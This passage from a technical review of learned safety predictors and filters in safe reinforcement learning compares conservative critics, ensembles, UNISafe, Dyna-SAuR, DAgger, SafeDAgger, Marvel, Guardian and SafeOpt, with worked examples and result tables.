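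- The term with $(s,a)\sim D$ lowers the predicted risk of the actions in the records.
- The squared term keeps the predictions close to what the records show.
- The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the overestimate.

If the policy acts just as the records do, the two terms inside the large brackets cancel. To see what happens otherwise, suppose the critic stores a separate number for every state and action, and let $\beta(a\mid s)$ be the share of action $a$ among the recorded actions in state $s$. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

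$$Q(s,a)=y+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

Suppose 5% of the recorded actions at one spot on the ledge turn towards the drop, but the current policy turns that way 20% of the time. With $\alpha=0.05$, the critic adds 0.15 to the estimated risk of turning and subtracts 0.008 from the estimated risk of the other actions. The average adjustment, weighted by how often the policy chooses each action, is never negative, and here it is about 0.024.

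The formula raises the predicted risk of unfamiliar actions in familiar states. It does not directly change the estimates for a stretch of ledge the robot has never visited, which depend on how the network generalises. The formula can also make a false alarm worse. The store keeps only the actions the agent executed, so if the policy keeps proposing an action that the filter blocks, training keeps raising that action's predicted risk, and no record is ever added that could lower it.

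The filter draws 100 actions from the policy and executes the one with the lowest predicted risk, whether or not any of them meets the safety threshold. The lowest of 100 estimates tends to be too low, an effect called the optimizer's curse. If the actions were equally risky and the critic's errors independent, the chosen estimate would be too low by about 2.5 standard deviations of the critic's error. Similar actions share much of their error, so the real effect is smaller, but a critic used this way still needs some upward bias to compensate.

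Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit how far the policy can change in one update, which limits how far its visits can shift. They prove that, with high probability, the new policy's chance of failure is at most

$$c+e-T\Delta+\gamma\,T^2 m\sqrt{2\delta}, \qquad T=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

where $c$ is the chosen limit, $e$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate, and $\delta$ is the limit on the policy change. $m$ is the most that the new policy's next action changes the expected risk in any state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, $T$ is 100 and the last term is about $1{,}400\,m$. The overestimate has to be about 14 times $m$ to cancel it.

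The experiments tested the method on five simulated tasks. In two of them, a point and a car each had to cross a maze with traps. In another two, a robot arm had to push a block, in one case without toppling it and in the other without leaving a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The baselines were an ordinary agent, the same agent with a penalty of 10 for each failure, an established constrained method, and an agent whose safety critic relied on disagreement within an ensemble.

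Bharadhwaj and colleagues report that their method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe methods, with equal or higher task rewards. The constrained method and the ensemble critic also got close to zero failures, but much later in training.

Even with the limit set to zero, the agents failed quite a few times early on, and their failure rate took about 500 episodes to fall below the limit. The critic learns about danger only from a signal that a failure has happened, so before the first failure, its overestimates reflect how rare actions are in the records rather than how dangerous they are. Stricter limits reduced failures but also slowed progress on the task.

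### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar states

Tabbara and Sibai apply the same idea to states, for a filter trained on a fixed dataset. Their predictor is a barrier function $B$, which gives each state a safety score that should be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter makes the smallest change to an action that keeps the score from falling too fast. To the usual training objective they add

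$$\frac{w}{N}\sum_{x}\tau\ln\sum_{v}\exp\left(\frac{B(x'_v)}{\tau}\right)$$

For each of the $N$ recorded safe states $x$, the algorithm draws random actions $v$ and predicts the resulting states $x'_v$ with a learned model of movement. It then minimises the logarithm of the sum of $\exp(\text{score}/\tau)$ over these predicted states. This logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it mainly lowers the highest scores. With two predicted states that score 1.0 and 0.2, and $\tau$ set to 0.5, the higher-scoring state receives 83% of the total gradient.

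Some random actions lead to familiar states, and the term lowers those states' scores too. But familiar states have labels, and the rest of the objective uses them to raise the scores of the safe ones again. Unfamiliar states have no labels, so their scores stay low.

The tests covered navigation around an obstacle, the same task from overhead images, and two simulated robots with speed limits. The baselines included the same filter without the extra term and an older method that labels a state unsafe if an action that was unlikely in the data leads there. The table covers the image task and averages the results for two controllers that imitate recorded runs.

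| Filter | Runs that reached the goal | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 29% |
| Without the extra term | 73% | 11% |
| With the extra term | 90% | 0% |
| Unlikely states labelled unsafe | 97% | 12% |

A third controller, designed by hand, did worse with the conservative filter, reaching the goal in 58% of runs and colliding in 4%. In the simpler navigation task, the extra term made almost no difference because the filter had no collisions even without it.

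In the simpler task, the older method's definition of "unfamiliar" was too crude. Recorded runs lay close together, so other runs had passed safely through many of the states it labelled unsafe. Adding that filter cut the share of runs in which the controller reached the goal from 94% to 8%.

On the swimming robot, the average cost of speeding across five controllers was 1.49 without a filter, 2.34 with the ordinary barrier function, and 0.59 with the conservative one, where anything below 1 counts as safe. The conservative filter reduced the average reward only from 0.32 to 0.30. With one of the controllers, however, the cost was still above 1 on both robots under the conservative filter, and the method has no formal guarantee.

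### Averaging the most pessimistic predictors

Another way to detect thin data is to train several predictors and see where they disagree. Ju and colleagues train five, each from different random weights. They combine the outputs with a *tail average* (also called conditional value at risk), which is the mean of the most pessimistic share of the predictions. They set that share to 0.4, so the tail average of five predictions is the mean of the two highest risks.

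If the five predictors predict risks of 5%, 7%, 10%, 40% and 50%, the ordinary average is 22% and the tail average is 45%. If all five predict 10%, both averages are 10%. The method therefore adds caution only where the predictors disagree.

This can counteract the optimizer's curse. Suppose again that ten routes each have a true risk of 10%, every predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the robot takes the route with the lowest combined estimate. The table shows the average predicted risk of the route it takes.

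| Share of the error variance common to all five predictors | One predictor | Average of five | Tail average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10% |
| Half | 3.8% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| All | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

With independent errors, the tail average happens to cancel the curse almost exactly. With identical errors it achieves nothing, because the predictors never disagree.

Predictors trained on the same data are likely to share errors. If no record contains ice, the data gives none of the five predictors any evidence that ice is slippery. Kang and colleagues found that networks' outputs often move towards the same constant on unfamiliar inputs, and that this constant depends on the training data. If all five predictors moved to a 1% risk, they would agree, and their tail average would be 1%.

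Ju and colleagues trained their predictors on flat ground and tested them on both flat and uneven ground. On uneven ground, the ensemble's share of missed hazards rose from 8.0% to 17.6%, while its false alarms fell from 7.4% to 6.1%. If the unfamiliar ground had made the ensemble more cautious, false alarms should have risen. The ensemble still missed fewer hazards there than their version of the *SafeFall* predictor, which missed 24.8%.

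The ensemble's disagreement can also be a false alarm. In one run on uneven ground, it rose as a variant of the predictor that relied on the simulator's standard physics predicted a sharp drop in safety. The filter changed the robot's actions, but the score for the state the robot reached stayed close to 1 (safe).

In simulation, the researchers compared the full system with an agent trained under randomised conditions and with the same agent plus an ordinary learned barrier function. They added noise to the robot's actions or shoved it, on flat and uneven ground. Under frequent action noise, the agent without a filter almost always failed, while the full system completed a large share of its runs. The full system also had the highest success rates when the robot was shoved.

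None of these comparisons changes only the ensemble, so they don't show how much the tail average contributes. The horizon used for the results is also unclear, since the list of settings gives 5 steps and the main text recommends 25.

The same ensemble also loosens the filter where the predictors disagree, which seems to work against the tail average. With the published settings, the loosening matters only when the action has little effect on predicted safety. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3, the loosening halves the correction when one unit of action changes the safety score by about 0.01. At that sensitivity, raising the score by 0.1 without the loosening would take a ten-unit change in the action, which could itself throw the robot off balance.

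### Treating unfamiliarity as a failure

A filter can also avoid states simply because they are unfamiliar. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, which does this for robots that work from camera images. UNISafe uses a *world model*, a network that compresses images into a short list of numbers and predicts how an action will change those numbers. The filter learns entirely from futures that this model predicts.

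Those predictions can be misleading. In one example, a simulated car drove towards a danger zone that the training data did not cover. As soon as the car entered the zone, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place elsewhere. Checking whether the predicted state looked familiar would have missed this error, so the method instead checks whether the combination of the current state and the action is familiar.

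They train an ensemble to predict the next state, with each member giving a range of outcomes as a probability distribution $p_k$. Their measure of unfamiliarity is

$$u = H\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)$$

where $K$ is the number of members and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Suppose a robot brakes on gravel. If every member predicts a slide of anywhere between 0 and 20 centimetres, the outcome is uncertain but the members agree, and $u$ is zero. If one member confidently predicts no slide and another confidently predicts 20 centimetres, $u$ is large.

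A state counts as a failure if $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$ or if a classifier recognises a known failure. The safety margin is therefore

$$\min\left\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\right\}$$

where $\ell(z)$ is the classifier's score for the compressed state $z$, negative for a failure, and $\kappa$ is a scaling factor. The filter then learns which states allow the robot to keep this margin positive from then on. If a proposed action would lead out of those states, a fallback policy takes over. The filter can thus turn the robot back before it reaches unfamiliar territory.

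Seo and colleagues use held-out recordings to set the threshold so that few familiar runs trigger many alarms. This puts a statistical limit on false alarms in familiar conditions, but not on how many unfamiliar hazards the filter misses.

In a test on a simulated car, with data that contained no failures, the filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut its accuracy on unsafe states to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 cut its accuracy on safe states to 85%.

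In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without the top one falling off. The researchers ran each method from 1,000 starting positions. Runs that neither succeeded nor failed ran out of time.

| Method | Success | Failure | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Conservative training, first version | 63% | 33% | 4% |
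| Conservative training, second version | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, counting random noise as unfamiliarity | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the filter based only on recorded failures, though one run in five still failed. It intervened in 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the other filter. The version that also counted random noise failed slightly less often but left more than a quarter of runs unfinished.

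Conservative training did worse here than the filter for known failures, but Tabbara and Sibai found that it did far better than a method that labels unfamiliar states unsafe. In both papers, the losing approach was a baseline for the researchers' own method, and the details differ a great deal. The older labelling method used a fixed cut-off on how likely an action was, while UNISafe measures disagreement and calibrates its threshold. How well a method measures unfamiliarity may matter more than which of the two approaches it takes.

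The researchers also tried UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga. They replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and fewer of them ended in a collapse with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the world model can be wrong even in familiar conditions, where the ensemble gives no warning. The ensemble is also separate from the world model, so it may not reflect the actual gaps in what that model has learned.

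### A permitted region that grows

A filter that blocks everything unfamiliar would keep the agent close to its original data. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, address this by training the model, the filter and the policy in turn. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, begins with a set of recorded data and repeats three steps:

1. An ensemble of seven networks learns to predict how the system moves.
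2. A filter learns inside this model to avoid both failures and states where the model is too uncertain.
3. A policy learns the task in the real environment behind the filter, and its records go into the data for the next round.

Suppose the ledge robot has data for the first ten robot-lengths, and the model's predictions stay reliable for two more. The filter then lets the robot drive to 12. The new data may make the model reliable up to 14, and the filter would then let the robot drive that far. The permitted region grows only if the model generalises a little beyond its data, so a safe area behind a stretch that the model never learns to predict would stay closed. The region would also grow across a patch of ice if all seven networks wrongly predicted that it was safe.

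The filter earns 1 point for each step in the permitted region and loses $1/(1-\gamma)$ points for leaving it, which is 100 points at the discount factor of 0.99 used in training. These rewards alone would favour a filter that blocks nearly every action, so the training also penalises restrictiveness. In a task with one control, a force between −1 and 1, a strict setting might allow only forces above 0.5, while a loose one might allow all forces above −0.5. The penalty favours the loose setting if both are equally safe. Without this penalty, the filter still prevented failures in the pole-balancing task, but the agent earned less reward.

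The experiments used a cart that had to reach a goal while balancing a pole, and a simulated two-legged walker. The baselines were a constrained method, a filter that learns by interacting with the task itself, and a model-based agent with no safety mechanism. Each method had ten training runs per task.

Eisele and colleagues report at most one failure on the cart task, and at least a hundred times fewer failures than the baselines on both tasks. Dyna-SAuR earned the most reward of the safe methods on the cart and about as much as the constrained method on the walker. The agent with no safety mechanism earned more than any of them.

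These totals exclude the initial data, which took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker, the equivalent of 100 rounds of Dyna-SAuR's own data collection. The data came from a controller that could already balance, with noise added and every second action replaced by a random one. To make the comparison fair, the researchers let the two safe baselines train for the same number of steps before counting failures, so the totals omit any failures during those steps.

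The permitted region grew well beyond the initial data on the cart, where the goal lay far outside it. It grew less on the walker, whose state has 17 dimensions, and the walker's reward levelled off. The researchers regard this as a limitation of the method.

### When inflated risks mislead the policy

Overestimates can do harm even if they never block a safe action. Many algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of the critic's output, which is how predicted risk changes with the action. Suppose the true risk is 2% if the robot steers towards the wall, 10% if it goes straight and 40% if it steers towards the drop. If the critic adds 20 points to all three, the slope stays the same, but if it predicts 90% for all three, the slope is zero and the policy can no longer learn which way to steer.

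Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, argue that conservative critics often flatten the slope in this way. Their remedy, the Uncertain Safety Critic, concentrates the caution on examples that are both unfamiliar and costly. They score the unfamiliarity of an example as

$$u=g^\top\left(\sum_i g_i g_i^\top+\delta I\right)^{-1}g$$

where $g$ describes how the critic's output for this example depends on each of its weights, the $g_i$ describe the same for the examples in the training batch, and $\delta I$ is a small stabilising term. The score is about 0.01 for an example that resembles 99 others in the batch, and close to 1 for one that resembles none. The conservative part of the objective then gets the weight $\log(1+u)$, doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average.

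Minimising the published objective lowers the predicted cost of random actions and raises that of recorded ones, which is the opposite of what Bharadhwaj and colleagues do. This may be a misprint, or the method may overestimate risk only for recorded examples.

To make up for missing data, the algorithm also picks the most unfamiliar examples after each update, estimates their costs from the nearest high-confidence examples, and trains the critic on those estimates.

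The table compares three critics on six simulated tasks. Each cell gives the average reward and then the average cost per episode.

| Task (cost limit) | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car to goal, level 1 (1.0) | 6.60, 1.02 | 6.56, 1.03 | 6.55, 0.96 |
| Car to goal, level 2 (5.0) | 7.54, 5.65 | 8.65, 5.28 | 8.84, 5.05 |
| Car to buttons, level 1 (5.0) | 5.12, 5.96 | 5.48, 5.57 | 6.38, 6.01 |
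| Car to buttons, level 2 (5.0) | 2.48, 4.04 | 6.45, 6.49 | 7.69, 6.32 |
| Robot arm (5.0) | 1.98, 3.18 | −1.53, 3.91 | 3.92, 3.20 |
| Half-cheetah (0.1) | 3.19, 0.32 | 4.13, 2.71 | 3.76, 0.20 |

The new critic had a lower cost than the conservative critic in five tasks and a higher reward in four, though many of the differences are small compared with the variation between episodes. The new critic's average cost was above the limit in four tasks. Bethell and colleagues highlight a cost reduction of nearly 40% in the first button task, but that is relative to an agent with no safety constraint, and the conservative critic had a lower cost there than the new one.

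In the second goal task, the researchers also compared the slopes of each critic's cost map with those of the true one. The mean squared error was 0.58 for the ordinary critic, 1.95 for the conservative one and 0.10 for their own. This is good evidence that conservative training can distort the slope, but weaker evidence that the distortion harms the policy, because in the same task the conservative critic led to more reward and less cost than the ordinary one. The robot arm results support the argument better, since the conservative critic did worse than the ordinary one there on both measures.

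The step that fills in missing costs seems to matter for safety, as average costs were higher in all six tasks without it. But it relies on unfamiliar cases resembling their neighbours. For example, an icy patch between two dry stretches of ledge would get the same low cost as the dry stretches.

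## Updating the predictor while the agent learns

The alternative to overestimating risk in unfamiliar states is to collect data about them by running the current agent, finding out which of the states it reaches are dangerous, and retraining the predictor. This brings the training states closer to the ones the agent actually reaches, but someone has to label the new states, and on real hardware some labels come from failures.

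How often the designers retrain the predictor affects how many failures occur. The trained agent on the raised platform drives to the ledge in 80% of its runs and falls in 32% of all runs. If the designers retrain after ten runs, the agent will have fallen about three times. If they wait for 1,000 runs, it will have fallen about 320 times, although far fewer falls would have shown that the ledge breaks a 5% risk limit.

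Old data can also dilute new data, and new data helps only if the predictor can tell dangerous cases from safe ones. Suppose the predictor's inputs don't show which place the robot is in, so it outputs the same average risk everywhere. After 1,000 random runs, that average is 1.03%. If the designers add the trained agent's runs to the old ones, the average passes 5% only after about 146 new runs with 47 falls, and the filter then blocks every place.

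### DAgger, step by step

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the standard method for training a program on the states it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues designed it for imitation learning, where a program copies an expert:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program learns to imitate the recorded actions.
2. The program performs the task itself. For every state it reaches, the expert supplies the action the expert would have taken there.
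3. The algorithm adds these labelled states to all the earlier data.
4. It retrains the program on the whole collection and returns to step 2.

After the last round, the designers keep the version that did best in validation. In early rounds they can let the expert take control part of the time, so that a poor first version doesn't fill the data with states that a better one would never reach. Training a safety predictor this way would require the labeller to mark each state as dangerous or safe instead of naming an action.

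A program that learns only from the expert's states can lose an amount that grows with $\varepsilon T^2$, because one error can lead to states where it has no training. DAgger avoids this growth by controlling the error on the program's *own* states. The argument treats each round as a test. The algorithm picks policy $\pi_i$ using the data from earlier rounds, and then measures its loss on the states that $\pi_i$ visits. Let

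$$\varepsilon_N=\min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb E_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}\left[\ell(s,\pi)\right]$$

be the average loss of the best single policy, chosen with hindsight, on the states from all $N$ rounds. Here $d_{\pi_i}$ is the visitation distribution of $\pi_i$, and $\ell$ is the loss from disagreeing with the expert. If the loss is strongly convex, retraining on all past data has a known property from the theory of online learning: the average loss over the rounds exceeds $\varepsilon_N$ by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. At least one policy must do as well as the average. That policy therefore has a loss close to $\varepsilon_N$ on the states it visits itself.

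If one error adds at most $u$ to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost of that policy is at most about $uT\varepsilon_N$. With $\varepsilon_N=0.1\%$, runs of 1,000 steps and $u=3$, this bound is 3, plus a constant that doesn't grow with run length. When the same error rate was measured on the expert's states, the expected cost could be as high as 368.

The theorem applies only after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, and the good policy may not be the last one. If no single policy of the chosen type can match the expert on all the collected states, $\varepsilon_N$ is large, and so is the bound, however many rounds the designers run.

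Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the steering labels, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. A program trained only on the person's laps didn't improve when given more laps, because they were nearly all alike and seldom showed how to recover from a mistake. After five rounds of DAgger, the program almost never fell, and after 15 it never fell.

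In Super Mario Bros., the program trained on expert play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from further away, so its play contained no examples of standing right next to an obstacle. DAgger's program got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those states and the program learned to get out. DAgger helped less in handwriting recognition, where the only input that depends on the program's own output is its guess at the previous letter. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

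### What DAgger needs from its labeller

The expert has to label every state the learning program visits. That meant about 20,000 labels for 20 laps of the racing game and 100,000 for Mario. The Mario expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and few real robots have an expert like that.

The labels also have to be right in states that the expert would have avoided, which is hard for people. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2017) points out that people steer badly when their steering has no effect on the car, as is the case most of the time in DAgger.

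Finally, the expert must be able to recover from the program's mistakes. The game put the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall, so the early rounds did no damage. Using DAgger with a real robot near a ledge would mean running the robot half-trained to find the states that need labels, and a fall could damage it.

A safety predictor has one advantage over an imitator here. A person can sometimes label a state from a camera image, without waiting for a fall, if the danger comes from something the state contains, such as ice. Labeling a danger that shows only in the outcome requires a real or simulated failure.

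### SafeDAgger and the queries it misses

Zhang and Cho's method, SafeDAgger, reduces both problems by training a second network, a safety classifier, to decide when the program needs help. The classifier predicts, without asking the expert, whether the program's steering differs from the expert's by more than a set limit, not whether the car will crash. The limit was 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1 (a squared difference of 0.0025), and about a fifth of the initial training examples exceeded it.

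The program drives while the classifier outputs "safe". When the classifier outputs "unsafe", the expert takes over, and the algorithm adds that state and the expert's action to the training data. It discards the states that the classifier labeled "safe". Then it retrains both networks and repeats the process.

The researchers tested SafeDAgger in a car-racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three others for testing. The expert was a rule-based driver that could read the positions and speeds of all the cars. Over three rounds, SafeDAgger added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 labelled images. Ordinary DAgger was trained on the same number of images, but it had to query the expert about up to 390,000 per round, which in the last round was up to 39 times as many as SafeDAgger. SafeDAgger also learned faster, and after three rounds its program completed every test lap without help.

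The classifier was useful even before the first round. The program trained only on expert driving did badly alone, but it drove perfectly when the classifier could hand control to the expert, which happened 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. So the classifier can't have missed many of the cases that mattered in this simulator.

When the classifier misses an unsafe state, SafeDAgger has no direct way to detect the error. Suppose the program is about to steer wrongly and the classifier outputs "safe". The program keeps driving, the algorithm discards the state, and neither network receives a label for it. If the car drifts further and the classifier flags a later state, the networks may generalise from that state to the earlier one. If the car crashes first, the published algorithm records no label.

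With a safety filter, the errors that persist are false alarms. In SafeDAgger, a false alarm can be corrected because it brings in the expert, whose label shows that the program would have steered correctly. The errors that persist are instead missed queries, where the predictor fails to call the expert when it should.

Labelling a random sample of the states the classifier passes would expose some of its mistakes, but when mistakes are rare, finding them this way takes many labels. If the classifier passes 100,000 states and 100 of them are mistakes, labelling a random 1% takes 1,000 queries and finds about one mistake.

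### Old records can make a critic too cautious

DAgger can keep all its old data because an expert's advice about a state stays valid as the program improves. A safety critic's targets can go out of date, because they depend on what the agent does next. Suppose a quarter of the records of one careful step near the drop come from an early policy that fell 60% of the time afterwards, and the rest come from a later policy that fell 4% of the time. A critic that averages the outcomes will give the step a risk of 18%, although the risk is now 4%, and a filter with a limit of 10% will block the step.

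Srinivasan and colleagues designed the two-phase method in *Learning to be Safe* partly around this problem. In pre-training, the agent practises an easier task in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator, and the critic learns alongside the policy. In fine-tuning, the agent learns a harder task while the critic filters its actions. A simulated four-legged robot, for example, first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then at 0.4.

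During pre-training, the algorithm picks actions with a predicted risk just below the threshold, because these are the most informative about where the boundary lies. The algorithm trains the critic on a small store of recent runs instead of the policy's full history. The designers also choose the threshold in this phase, because trying different values on the real task would be unsafe.

The default threshold was 0.1. With the default discount of 0.7 per step, even a fall that is certain to happen seven steps later scores 0.08, so the filter would allow the action.

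While learning the harder tasks, the agent fell into a lava pit in about 1% of runs of the navigation task. The four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time, a third as often as the same learner without a critic. A simulated hand that had to turn a cube dropped it least often with the critic, but it also did the task less well than the learner without the filter. The researchers describe the filter as sometimes too cautious on this task.

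They also tested the four-legged robot with and without online training of the critic. With online training, the robot fell less often on average during pre-training and earned significantly more reward during fine-tuning. They attribute the extra reward to a less pessimistic critic. The comparison covers one robot and consists of learning curves, so it is weak evidence of the effect's size elsewhere.

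Distribution shift had made this critic overestimate risk, because its older data came from clumsier behaviour. Correcting this with fresh data can make an agent bolder, though fresh data can also make an agent more careful. Early in training, the critic overestimated risk so much that it rejected most safe actions. To deal with this, the researchers departed from their theory and drew the next action from the unfiltered policy when they calculated the critic's targets.

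### Marvel: wrong costs at the moment of change

Many designers would like to train a policy and a safety critic on recorded data, then continue learning in the real environment. *Marvel* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) found that simply continuing often works badly. It used ten simulated tasks in which an episode's total cost, which measures how often the agent broke the safety rules, had to stay at or below 20. In eight of the ten tasks, agents that started from the pretrained policy and critics ended with less reward than agents that started from scratch, though some of the differences were small.

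The pretrained cost critic had errors in both directions. Offline training had deliberately raised its estimates for unfamiliar actions, as conservative methods do. Its estimates for familiar actions were extremely low, because most of the recorded steps had no cost. The agent therefore stayed close to the recorded behaviour. For a long time, its costs were well below the limit, but it earned less reward than it could have.

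To measure the problem, Chen and colleagues ran the pretrained policy and calculated the rank correlation between the critic's ranking of situations and the ranking by actual cost. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and −1 means it is reversed. Their remedy, *value pre-alignment*, trains the critics further before the agent starts acting. It holds the policy fixed, drops the conservative penalty, and adds a term that raises estimates of both reward and cost where the policy is uncertain.

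| Task and starting points | Cost ranking before | Cost ranking after |
|---|---|---|
| BallCircle, from the dataset | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| BallCircle, random | −0.25 | 0.36 |
| CarRun, from the dataset | −0.43 | 0.49 |
| CarRun, random | −0.24 | 0.13 |

In three of the four tests, the original critic tended to rank less safe situations as safer. The realignment improved the rankings in all four, but they were still much less accurate for random starting points than for those from the dataset. This is to be expected, because the realignment uses only the old data. It removes errors introduced by the offline training objective, but adds no information about situations the data doesn't cover.

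The better estimates encourage the agent to explore, which raises its costs at first, so Marvel also changes how the penalty adapts. The agent maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. A suitable $\lambda$ is hard to carry over from offline training. In BallCircle, one offline method arrived at about 1,500, whereas online learning needed about 0.65. Marvel adjusts $\lambda$ with a standard PID controller, which responds to the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and how fast the excess is changing. It also adapts the strength of these responses during training.

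The table gives the final reward and then the cost for four of the tasks.

| Task | Pretrained policy | Learning from nothing | Simple continuation | Marvel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166, 11.0 | 242, 10.9 | 177, 18.5 | 604, 19.8 |
| CarRun | 544, 72.0 | 294, 7.2 | 391, 16.9 | 548, 18.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 113, 17.0 | 1,074, 28.8 | 974, 15.4 | 1,543, 20.3 |
| DroneCircle | 32, 6.0 | 0.8, 28.8 | 0.6, 18.3 | 118, 22.2 |

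Marvel got more reward than simple continuation in all ten tasks, and the most of any method in five. In each of the other five, at least one other method got more reward than Marvel and stayed within the cost limit. Marvel's final cost was slightly above the limit in two tasks.

Both parts of the method mattered. Costs took much longer to fall with realignment and an ordinary update of $\lambda$, and the agent hardly improved with the new controller alone. Even with the full method, cost spiked at the start of online learning in some tasks. The controller raises the penalty only after the agent has broken the rules for a while, which is acceptable in a simulator but could be expensive on a real machine.

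### Guardian: keeping the safety rule out of the learning

Marvel's agent has to balance reward and safety within one objective. *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. A Learner pursues reward with no safety penalty. A Guardian then replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that a fixed rule permits, and only the executed action is recorded. The Learner trains on a mixture of old and new data. The share of new data rises gradually to one half, so the training distribution never changes abruptly.

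The Guardian also affects how the Learner estimates future reward. When the method estimates the value of the next state, it counts only the actions the Guardian permits. Otherwise, if a forbidden shortcut across a gap would earn 10 points, the Learner would keep heading for the gap even though the Guardian would always block the jump. Cai and colleagues prove that repeated updates using only permitted actions converge in a simplified version of the algorithm.

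Removing the Guardian lowered the score in each of six Atari games. Keeping the Guardian but removing this correction to the estimates lowered the scores by about as much. In Breakout, for instance, the full method scored 562, compared with 434 without the Guardian and 416 without the correction. Using a filter that the learning algorithm doesn't account for can evidently be as bad for performance as using no filter.

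In the safety test, which used the game Seaquest, the median number of steps before the first violation was 9,634 with the Guardian and 4,156 with a learned classifier as the filter. The Guardian isn't a learned predictor, so this doesn't show that separating exploration from safety makes a learned predictor better. Someone writes the Guardian's rule in advance, and the rule doesn't get less reliable when the agent goes somewhere new. But the rule has to be correct, and designers often use a safety predictor to avoid the work of writing one.

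There is also reason to be cautious about the numbers. A filter that enforced exactly the rule the researchers used to count violations should have had none. The full method scores 7,245 on Seaquest in the main comparison but 3,062 in the comparison of filters, with no explanation for the difference. Two figures still have placeholder captions. Joystick commands have no natural distance between them, so it is unclear what the "nearest" permitted action means.

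### Expanding from a known safe set

All the methods so far either accept some failures during learning or rely on an expert or a rule to prevent them. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduces SafeOpt, an algorithm designed to learn without testing anything unsafe. It looks for the best setting of a system, such as a robot's speed, when the result of every trial must stay above a safety threshold. It starts from settings known to be safe and tests a new one only when earlier trials show that it is safe with high probability.

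That evidence depends on an assumption about smoothness. Suppose the wheeled robot must stay at least 10 centimetres from the drop, and that its closest distance to the drop shrinks by at most 50 centimetres for each extra metre per second of speed. If a trial at 1.0 metres per second shows a distance of at least 40 centimetres, the robot can safely try any speed up to 1.6, because the extra 0.6 can reduce the distance by at most 30 centimetres. If a trial at 1.6 then shows at least 30 centimetres, the robot can try speeds up to 2.0, and it continues in smaller steps as it gets closer to the limit.

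Trials are noisy, so the algorithm uses a *Gaussian process*, a model that gives an estimate and a confidence band for every setting. The band is narrow near past trials and wide far from them. The algorithm counts a setting as safe only if it would be safe even at the lower edge of its band. It then chooses its next trial from the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. A setting might be the best if the upper edge of its band is above the best result the algorithm can already guarantee.

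The guarantee holds only if the smoothness assumption is correct. If the distance in the example could shrink by 100 centimetres per metre per second, the trial at 1.6 might send the robot over the edge. If the designers assume a limit of 200 to be careful, the first step goes only to 1.15, and the search takes many more trials. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) removes the need to state such a limit and relies on the confidence band alone. This makes the method easier to use, but the band still depends on assumptions about how quickly results can change. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises most such methods for using smoothness in a way that adds another critical setting for designers to choose.

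That paper also criticizes most of the methods for working on a fixed grid of options. With ten values for each of six settings, the grid has a million points. A camera image used as a state has far more than six dimensions, so these methods suit tuning a few parameters much better than training a predictor for every state a robot might reach.

Avoiding failures leaves some safe settings unexplored. Sui and colleagues prove that SafeOpt converges to the best setting *reachable* under the safety constraint, which may not be the best safe setting. Suppose the robot's wheels vibrate at around 2.3 metres per second and bring it within 5 centimetres of the drop, but the vibration stops at higher speeds. The robot could drive safely at 2.8, but the algorithm never tests that speed because it can't get there by small safe steps. According to the quadrotor study, typical models can classify only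 settings close to past trials as safe, so the algorithm is slow to explore even the settings it can reach.

SafeOpt's guarantee requires a known safe start, a measured distance from failure, and a correct assumption about how fast that distance can change. These requirements are stricter than those of a learned filter whose permitted region grows, such as Dyna-SAuR's. A predictor that learns only from whether the robot fell has no measure of its distance from failure.

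### Repeated rounds with language models

Chatbot training uses the same loop. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (2023) replaces the second model with a reward model, which scores how helpful an answer is, and a *cost model*, which scores how harmful it is. The language model then maximises reward subject to a limit on cost, so the cost model is a safety predictor used as a constraint.

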